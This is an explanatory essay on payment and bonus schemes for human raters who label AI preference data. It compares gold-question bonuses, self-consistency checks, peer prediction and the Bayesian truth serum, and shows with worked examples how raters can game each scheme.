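With a threshold of 50%, each correct answer doubles the bonus, which gives the scheme its name. If a worker is 60% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies their expected bonus by 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. With a threshold of 75%, the same answer would multiply the expected bonus by only 0.8, so the worker does better by skipping the question. Answering raises the expected bonus only when the worker's confidence is above the threshold.

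When a rater chooses between two answers, a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the threshold has to be above 50%. Suppose a company sets it at 75%, checks five gold questions and pays up to $10, with a minimum of zero. A rater who gets all five right earns $10. One who gets four right and skips one earns $7.50, and one who gets four right and one wrong earns nothing. A rater who picks at random on all five has about a 3% chance of earning the $10, which averages 31 cents.

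Shah and Zhou prove that their payment rule is the only one that encourages honest skipping and also meets their "no-free-lunch" condition, under which someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets only the minimum payment. They also show that, of all the rules that encourage honest skipping, theirs pays the least to people who answer at random. In preliminary experiments on Mechanical Turk with over 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell, often by half or more, for the same cost or less. Some of that improvement presumably came from workers skipping questions they would otherwise have got wrong, rather than from more careful work.

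The scheme is awkward for preference work, partly because it assumes that each question has one right answer. A rater who is 90% sure of every answer and answers all 20 gold questions in a batch has only a 12% chance of any bonus, and many people would prefer a smaller, safer one. With only five gold questions, a rater who skips everything gets $2.37 for doing no work. Skipping also removes the close pairs from the dataset, and a developer may need those pairs to teach a reward model finer differences in quality.

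### Aiming just above the pass mark

Two papers from 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs* and Liu and colleagues' study of gold questions, apply economists' principal-agent model to preference labels. In this model, a company announces how it will pay, and the rater then chooses how much attention to give. Each side wants to maximise its own payoff:

rater's payoff = value of the pay − cost of the effort

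company's payoff = value of the labels − pay

The pay has to be good enough for the rater to take the job, and the rater will choose the level of attention that suits them best rather than the level the company wants. If the company could observe attention directly, it could pay for the right amount. If it can only check a sample of answers, the rater's pay depends partly on luck. Raters who dislike risk need extra money to accept this, so the company ends up worse off than if it could observe attention. Both papers calculate how quickly this loss shrinks as the number of checks grows.

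If raters could choose only between 90% and 74% accuracy, a pass-or-fail bonus would quickly approach the ideal as gold questions were added. With 200 gold questions and a pass mark of 170, the careful rater would pass about 99% of the time and the careless one almost never. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) proved that, with a limited number of effort levels, the gap between the bonus and the ideal shrinks exponentially.

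But real raters can choose any level of care, and someone who passes 99% of the time can take slightly less care and still usually pass. The next table illustrates this with a $10 bonus and a pass mark of 85%. It assumes that each extra percentage point of accuracy takes effort that the rater values at 20 cents. The rater keeps raising their accuracy as long as another point adds more than 20 cents to the expected bonus.

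| Gold questions | Pass mark | Accuracy that suits the rater best |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 93% |
| 200 | 170 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1,700 | 87% |

When a company checks few answers, a rater has to aim well above the pass mark to avoid missing the bonus through bad luck. More checks reduce the role of luck, so if the pass mark stays the same, the rater can aim closer to it and be less careful. A company that wants 93% accuracy should raise the pass mark as it adds checks.

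In the general model, the rater's margin above the pass mark shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks. Even if the company adjusts the pass mark and the bonus, its gap from the ideal shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √(n × log n), much more slowly than when raters have a few fixed levels of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves this for checks that a rater either passes or fails. Liu and colleagues extend the result to a wider range of measurements, such as quality scores for answers that people write themselves.

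### Paying for each correct answer

A linear bonus pays a fixed amount for each correct check. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the gap between a linear bonus and the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and that no other type of contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to a quarter under a linear bonus, but only to about 44% under a pass-or-fail one. An unlucky mistake can also lose an annotator the whole pass-or-fail bonus, rather than just the payment for one check.

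A linear bonus can still cost more in practice. In the example of 20 gold questions, the careful rater gets an average of 18 right and the careless one 14.8. To make care worth an extra $6.70, the company would have to pay about $2.10 per correct answer. The careful rater's bonus would then average around $38, compared with $8.70 under the pass-or-fail scheme. To spend no more in total, the company would have to cut base pay by about $29, and raters might reasonably object to having so much of their pay depend on a check they can't see. Paying only for correct answers above a certain number would cost less, but would bring back something like a pass mark.

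Liu and colleagues point out that a pass mark also gives the company clearer control over how much care a rater takes. When raters are paid per correct answer, each one decides how much care is worth taking.

The mathematical advantage of the linear bonus also depends on how much raters dislike risk. In the model, with a suitable linear bonus, a rater who cares only about average pay would work as well as in the ideal case, even with few checks. A rater who receives a small bonus every week for a year is probably closer to caring only about average pay than one who does a single batch, since good and bad luck even out over time.

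These proofs and simulations show how the gap changes as the number of checks increases, but not how large it is with 20 checks. They also assume that the company knows roughly how burdensome each rater finds the work. An experiment that randomly assigned preference raters to the two types of bonus would be a better guide to which one to use.

### Checking raters against themselves

Gold questions can't cover comparisons that have no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests showing the rater some randomly chosen comparisons twice and basing the bonus on how often the two labels match. In the attentive-or-random model, a rater who always guesses matches half the time. For everyone else, the paper gives the chance of a match as:

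chance of a match = (1 + attention × steadiness) / 2

Steadiness is 1 if attentive raters always repeat their choice, and 0 if their second choice is no more predictable than a coin flip. (The formula treats attention as the same on both occasions. If attention varies independently from one showing to the next, it should enter squared, as in the earlier formula for measuring fatigue.)

The same kind of formula describes how often a rater agrees with an expert, but it replaces steadiness with a measure of how far attentive raters and experts share clear preferences. Guessers match an expert's answer or their own earlier answer 50% of the time, so the check that attentive raters pass more often is more informative. On close pairs, attentive raters agree with experts barely more often than guessers do, but a rater with stable tastes might repeat their own choice 90% of the time. A repeated question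 is then far better than an expert's answer for telling that rater from a guesser.

Repeating questions also avoids the cost of paying experts to check labels. In the paper's example, a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, and an expert would have to check a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this for every rater could have the experts do the labelling instead.

How much better self-consistency checks work than expert checks depends on how consistently attentive raters answer repeated questions. The paper's main simulation of bonuses assumes that these raters change only 1% of their labels. The paper reports a similar pattern for other values, but real preferences can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed 32% of their choices after three days. If they were all paying full attention, attentive raters would pass only 68% of repeated checks, and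 expert checks would be more informative wherever attentive raters agree with experts more than 68% of the time. The raters in the OpenAI summary project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but a company should measure how consistent its trusted raters are before paying bonuses for consistency.

Repeating pairs sooner would produce more matches, but a careless rater can also remember an earlier choice.

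More seriously, a bonus for self-consistency gives careless raters a reason to stop guessing and follow a fixed rule. A rater who guesses passes only half the checks, but one who always picks the longer answer passes them all without reading any more. The bonus could therefore replace random errors with errors that raters share, making the dataset worse while consistency scores improve. Swapping the two answers when a pair is repeated catches raters who always choose the left-hand one. The company would still need some gold questions where the shorter answer is clearly better, to catch those who always choose the longer one.

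### Gold questions that look like ordinary comparisons

Liu and colleagues argue that a good gold question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If raters can recognise the gold questions, they can save their effort for those. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions.

To find suitable pairs, Liu and colleagues pick the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the recorded one over 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of pairs. Selecting pairs this way saves a lot of expert time, but the gold questions may reflect the model's faults. If the model favours longer answers, many of its most confident pairs will be ones where the longer answer won, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will do well.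 Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the selection, and this kind of pattern is something they should look for.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs of AI answers. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For half the participants, these were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response to get the bonus. Surveys commonly use instructions like this to check attention.

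| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones better, but the evidence is weak. Each person judged seven pairs, and the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer per person. The paper reports no significance test for that difference. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people who passed the checks were better at close calls.

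Some attentive people may also have failed the checks with added instructions. The researchers chose the required response at random, and for a question about using social media to hurt an ex-partner, they told participants to pick the more harmful answer. Someone who took the safety guidelines seriously could have refused and failed the check. People who disagree with the dataset about what counts as safe would tend to fail the ordinary-looking checks and score badly on the other pairs, however carefully they read. Part of the 11-point gap may therefore reflect differences of opinion.

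The experiment compared types of check under a single pay scheme. According to the paper's appendix, everyone received the same base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by passing both checks, and participants knew this before they started. Because no group worked for base pay alone, the results don't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### When an AI suggestion earns the bonus

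An accuracy bonus gives raters less reason to be careful if they can usually choose the right label without effort. Some projects show raters an AI model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. If the suggestion is right 95% of the time, a rater who accepts every suggestion will get at least 17 of 20 gold questions right about 98% of the time, and has almost nothing to gain by reading the answers.

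*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models what a company has to pay raters to keep checking an AI's suggestions. Checking a suggestion improves the label only if the suggestion is wrong. If a check takes effort the rater values at 50 cents and always reveals the truth, the company has to pay at least $2.50 per correct label when the AI is wrong 20% of the time (0.50 / 0.20). The minimum rises to $10 at an error rate of 5% and $50 at 1%. As the AI approaches perfect accuracy, the cost of keeping raters attentive grows without limit.

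The paper proposes adding "sentinel tasks", which make the reward for effort independent of how often the AI makes a mistake. For example, a company could plant a wrong suggestion in 5% of items and pay raters $10 for each one they correct. Checking any item would then be worth at least 50 cents on average, however good the AI became.

Planted suggestions wouldn't help against raters who secretly ask their own chatbot. To catch them, the company would need gold questions that chatbots tend to get wrong and careful people get right, and those will become harder to find as chatbots improve.

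### Objections to paying for agreement

One objection to these bonuses is that they may encourage raters to conform rather than take more care. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that OpenAI tested whether applicants for the InstructGPT project agreed with its researchers, and also had them write answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded. The team said it aimed to align the model to the researchers' own preferences. Paying raters to agree with the researchers makes sense for that aim. But if a developer wants to learn what users prefer, the same bonus gives raters a reason to hide their own opinions and predict the researchers' instead.

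People with unusual tastes can miss the bonus even if they work carefully. Suppose a rater pays full attention but disagrees with the answer key on four of the 20 gold questions, perhaps because they like shorter answers. They give the expected answer 90% of the time on the other 16 questions and 10% of the time on those four. This rater averages 14.8 correct answers, the same as the person who guesses on 40% of items. But they get the 17 needed for the bonus only 8% of the time, compared with 20% for the guesser. Over several months, the bonus would push out careful people with minority tastes faster than some careless ones.

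The usual way to protect honest differences of taste is to use only gold questions with clear answers. A company could give candidate questions to trusted raters from varied backgrounds and keep the ones on which nearly all of them agree. However, raters could then pass the check while guessing on everything difficult. For subjective decisions, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which reviews bonuses in studies of people making decisions with AI, suggests judging performance partly through open-ended questions. Reviewers could grade the written reasons that many preference projects already collect, although people can write convincing reasons for choices they didn't make.

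Gold questions also stop working as checks once raters recognise them. If a company has a pool of 40 and randomly puts 20 of them in each batch, then by a rater's third batch about three quarters of the gold questions will be ones they have already seen. Ordinary comparisons rarely come up twice, so raters can guess that a repeated one is a check. Raters could also work together to identify gold questions, as Checco, Bates and Demartini described in 2018. If raters then take care only on the questions they recognise, the company pays bonuses for good work on a tenth of the batch and gets careless labels on the rest.

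The company can slow this down by replacing gold questions regularly, but that is expensive if experts have to write each one. Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011 that software could create them by altering items that already had reliable labels. For comparisons of AI answers, the software could take two copies of a good answer, reword one so that they don't look identical, and change a date or a dose in the other. The company would know which answer was worse, and a rater who only skimmed would often miss the error. Such questions could test fact-checking without being obvious or easy, but they would be less useful for humour, tone or the right amount of detail, where it is hard to make a change that every careful reader would consider a mistake.

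## Paying for honest opinions when there is no answer key

Two careful raters can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being wrong, so a company can't reward care by checking their labels against a correct answer. Paying raters for making the same choice when a pair is repeated doesn't ensure care either, because a rater who always picks the longer poem would also be consistent. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payment rules based on how a rater's label compares with other raters' labels.

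### Paying raters to match each other

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a rater whenever a second rater gives the same label. Suppose a match earns $1 and a rater values the effort of reading a pair carefully at 10 cents. Two careful raters agree on 73% of pairs, about as often as InstructGPT's raters did, and each picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs. This table shows the first rater's average earnings per pair, minus the cost of effort.

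| First rater | Second rater reads carefully | Second rater always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 63 cents | 50 cents |
| Always picks the longer answer | 60 cents | $1.00 |

If the second rater reads carefully, the first earns 3 cents more by doing the same. Careful reading by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing behaviour alone. But always picking the longer answer is also an equilibrium, and it pays each rater 37 cents more. If careful reading took more than 13 cents' worth of effort, it would no longer be an equilibrium.

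Raters could all end up judging by length without talking to each other. Each only has to guess which feature the others will use, and length is easy to see.

Output agreement can also penalize honesty. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer paid for agreeing with the next one will hide the complaint. A rater paid for agreement has the same incentive to misreport when they prefer the shorter answer but expect most people to prefer the longer one.

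Even without offering a bonus, a vendor gives raters an incentive to match their colleagues' labels if it drops raters whose labels often differ.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed paying raters according to how well their reports predict another rater's. Their example is about product reviews, but the same numbers work for preference labels. Suppose answer A always comes from a newer model, and there are two equally common kinds of pair. 85% of raters prefer A in the first kind, and 45% do in the second. Nobody knows which kind a given pair is.

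Before reading, a rater should expect another rater to prefer A 65% of the time. If the rater reads the answers and prefers A, the pair is more likely to be of the first kind, and the chance that another rater prefers A rises to 71.2%. If the rater prefers B, it falls to 53.6%. The company works out these probabilities from the reported label, then pays according to the probability it had given to the second rater's actual label:

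payment = $2 + $1 × ln(probability given to the second rater's label)

| First rater reports | Second rater reports A | Second rater reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| B | $1.38 | $1.23 |

Under peer prediction, a rater who prefers B can expect $1.31 for reporting B and $1.24 for reporting A. Under output agreement, the same rater would do better to report A, because the second rater will probably choose A. Peer prediction removes that incentive because a report of B produces a nearly even prediction of the second rater's label, which costs the first rater little whichever label the second gives.

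The raters don't have to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust the company to do it properly. They must also believe that other raters are honest, and they must share the company's view of how opinions usually divide. Someone who knows that their taste is unusual doesn't share that view, and may earn more by reporting what they think others prefer. The company could estimate the percentages from past labels, but it would need separate estimates for poems, tax questions and code, and any shortcuts that raters took in the past would distort them.

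Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium here either. If everyone reports A without reading, each person earns $1.66, compared with an average of $1.37 when everyone is honest.

The reward for careful reading is also small. If the other raters are honest, a careful rater earns only 2.4 cents more per pair than one who always reports A. Miller and colleagues show that a company can compensate raters for their effort by multiplying the variable part of the payment. If careful reading takes five extra minutes and the rater could otherwise earn $20 an hour, the company would have to multiply the variable part by about 70. The payment for a single pair could then vary by more than $60 depending on luck.

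### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule that takes away the reward for blind agreement. It doesn't require the company to know how opinions divide. In its simplest form, the rule has two steps:

1. Two raters label the same pair, and the first earns $1 if their labels match.
2. The company takes one label from a pair that only the first rater saw and one from a different pair that only the second rater saw. If these two labels match, the first rater loses $1.

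When careful raters judge different pairs, their choices match only by chance, so the second step removes the agreement that is due to chance. The company can add $1 to every payment so that nobody owes money. The table gives average payments before that addition, assuming that software randomly places each answer on the left or right and records which side the rater chose.

| What both raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Average payment |
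|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 73% | 50% | 23 cents |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always pick the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

The rule works against raters who flip a coin or always choose the left answer. But raters who always choose the longer answer earn over twice as much as careful ones, because the longer answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

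Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than careful, honest work, assuming that a rater who makes no effort reports at random, without looking at the item. Their proof doesn't cover a rater who picks the longer answer, because that rater has looked at the item, though only long enough to see its length.

A company could close this loophole by recording whether the rater chose the longer or the shorter answer instead of the left or the right one. Always picking the longer answer would then earn nothing, while careful raters would still average 21 cents (0.73 − 0.52). But raters could then choose by another visible feature, such as the number of headings.

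Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that adding even a few trusted raters makes careful work essentially the only equilibrium. This result depends on the same assumption about effort. With the numbers above, if all the other regular raters pick the longer answer, careful reading pays better only when trusted raters supply more than three quarters of the labels used for comparison, even if it takes no effort.

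The rule also assumes that each item has a hidden right answer, which an attentive rater will find more often than not. This assumption is reasonable for a pair where one answer contains a false date. On a matter of taste, a careful rater who agrees with colleagues only 40% of the time would average minus 10 cents per pair, less than someone flipping a coin. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, by contrast, were meant for cases where there may be no right answer.

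### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of other people will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

The average is geometric, and a second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers B will usually give a higher estimate of B's popularity than someone who prefers A, and so will think B is likely to turn out surprisingly common.

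The two kinds of pair from the peer prediction example show how this works with many raters. Raters who prefer A predict that 71.2% of others will prefer A, while those who prefer B predict that 53.6% will prefer A.

| | First kind of pair | Second kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share for A | 85% | 45% |
| Average prediction for A | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| Average prediction for B | 31.0% | 37.5% |
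| Score for reporting A | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| Score for reporting B | −0.73 | +0.38 |

A rater who prefers B should think there is a 79% chance that the pair is of the second kind. On average, that rater scores +0.15 by reporting B and −0.19 by reporting A. Unlike peer prediction, this method doesn't require the company to know the percentages in advance, but the raters' beliefs still have to fit together as they do in the example.

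The truth serum also deals better with a shortcut that everyone knows about. If all raters choose the longer answer and predict that all the others will, the actual share equals the predicted share and everyone scores zero, below the average of about 0.08 for honest raters. A shortcut that raters underestimate is more dangerous. If raters predict that 60% will choose the longer answer and 75% do, those who chose it score +0.22. Those who chose the shorter one score −0.47, even if they were the only raters who read both answers.

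The main difficulty for preference work is that projects typically collect only one to five labels per pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the scheme's guarantees need the number of people judging each item to grow without limit. With five labels and a prediction of 30% for B, a rater who chooses B scores −0.41 if nobody else does and +0.29 if one other person does, so one colleague's choice decides whether the rater gains or loses. Another version works with small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by giving the same answer. Predicting the shares for every pair would also take time that raters could spend reading.

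### What people did when researchers paid them this way

Evidence on whether these rules work in practice is limited, and the largest experiment on peer prediction was discouraging. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk for 861 games. In each round, every player privately received a candy from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears. One kind of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other kind 70%. Players then claimed to have received one or the other.

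In about half of the games, three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player's pay depended on how their claim compared with the others'. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. They received a $1 base payment plus a bonus equal to their average payoff per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules under which honesty was an equilibrium.

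| Payment rule | Average payoff if all are honest | Games that settled on claims unrelated to the candy | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claiming M&M's pays $1.50 each | $0.91 | 46% | about 5% |
| All claiming the same candy, of either kind, pays $1.50 each | $0.98 | 36% | under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | under 5% | none |
| Unanimous claims pay only 15 cents each | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

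(The third column counts the main fixed patterns of claims. Under the third rule, another 11% of games seemed to settle on claims close to random.)

The last two rules stopped players from agreeing on a single candy but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out which answers would earn more under the payment table.

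In the remaining games, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when being honest is about as easy as being strategic. But the players on flat pay also had no one to coordinate with and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

Players in this game already know which candy they have, but raters have to read for several minutes to form an opinion. Flat pay may give raters too little reason to read, which strengthens the case for some kind of incentive. But the effort of reading also makes a shared shortcut more tempting than it was in the game. Coordinating on a shortcut is harder for raters because they don't normally see each other's labels, and a company could make it harder still by changing who is compared with whom and reporting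 only monthly totals.

Tests of the truth serum have had better results. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) report in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that it measurably improved honesty in large surveys where they knew the expected distribution of honest answers. Such surveys can reveal that some people in a group lied without identifying them. For example, if a thousand people toss coins in private and report 70% heads, they can't all be telling the truth. Gao and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their reward.

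These studies mostly tested whether people would reveal something they already knew. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) also relied mainly on recognition questions. Preference raters seldom have a reason to lie about their opinions. The company worries that they never formed any, and a payment rule that gets people to admit what they know may not motivate them to read 1,000 words.

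A 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen comes closer to rating work. They compared social and financial incentives for workers on an online labour market who analysed the content of a text or similar material. Workers were more accurate when money was at stake and the instructions asked them to think about how their peers would respond. According to Gao and colleagues, one of the financial incentives came with a description of the truth serum.

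This is encouraging for tasks with an expected answer, such as checking whether a response follows its instructions. But the improvement may have come from raters being told to think about other people's answers rather than from the scoring formula. For matters of taste, that instruction could be harmful because it asks raters to guess what others like.

### Versions for comparing AI answers

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design a payment rule for comparisons and name RLHF as a use for it. The rule assumes that preferences are broadly consistent, so that if answer A usually beats answer B, A also does at least as well as B against a third answer, C. Under a rule of this kind, a rater who says they prefer A to B can earn a bonus if a second rater prefers C to B, and pay a penalty if a third rater prefers C to A. If 60% of raters prefer C to B and 35% prefer C to A, then for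 each dollar at stake, reporting that A is better earns 25 cents on average and reporting that B is better loses 25 cents.

Each rater has to judge only one pair and doesn't have to predict anything. The rule needs at least three answers to the same prompt, which InstructGPT's sets of four to nine answers would provide but Nvidia's pairs would not. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, and they support the theory with two real-world datasets. But existing data can't show how raters would behave if their pay depended on the rule.

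Raters can exploit length under this scheme too. If they all pick the longer answer, a rater who reports that A beats B gains $1 when C's length falls between the two and nothing otherwise. With randomly chosen answers, that happens a third of the time, so the rater averages 33 cents. Honest raters with perfectly consistent shared preferences would earn the same amount, and real ones, who sometimes disagree, would earn less. The proof considers raters who base their reports on their own opinion of the pair, so it doesn't cover raters who rely on a feature they can all see.

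*Users as Annotators* (2025) studies labels from unpaid, unvetted chatbot users. The system shows a user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. A company could base bonuses for paid raters on the same signal without paying experts to check each pair. It would have to make sure the better model doesn't also write longer answers, or raters who just pick the longer answer would appear careful.

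None of the vendors or laboratories whose pay is described in earlier sections is reported to use peer prediction, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule or the truth serum. Vendors disclose little about how they calculate pay, so some may use one of these methods without saying so.

### Explaining the rule and living with the pay

A payment rule can only change how raters work if they understand it or trust the company that applies it. Gao and colleagues used an 11-page illustrated tutorial and a quiz, but only 79% of those who attempted the quiz passed within three tries, and their payment table had only four or eight entries. A logarithm of predicted shares would be harder to explain, and raters who already suspect a vendor of underpaying them may not accept a formula they can't check.

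As with other bonuses, luck matters less in long jobs. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, with $1 at stake per pair, a careful rater among other careful raters averages $4.60 over 20 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about $3. Over 200 comparisons, the average is $46 and the standard deviation is about $9.50. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes (2016) simulated several such rules on three million assessments from online courses. They link variable scores to unfairness and to difficulty in learning from the scores. A rater who works carefully but loses money one day may conclude that careful work doesn't earn more.

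The company also needs a second label for every comparison it uses to set pay. If a project normally collects one label per pair, labelling a tenth of the pairs twice would add about 10% to the cost of labelling, before any bonuses.

A company could test such a rule on a small scale by keeping everyone on hourly pay and giving a random half of its raters a bonus for agreeing with other raters more often than chance would predict. It could then give both groups gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse. If the bonus group did better on these questions, the rule would be encouraging care. If it did worse, its raters would probably be choosing longer answers as an easier way to agree.
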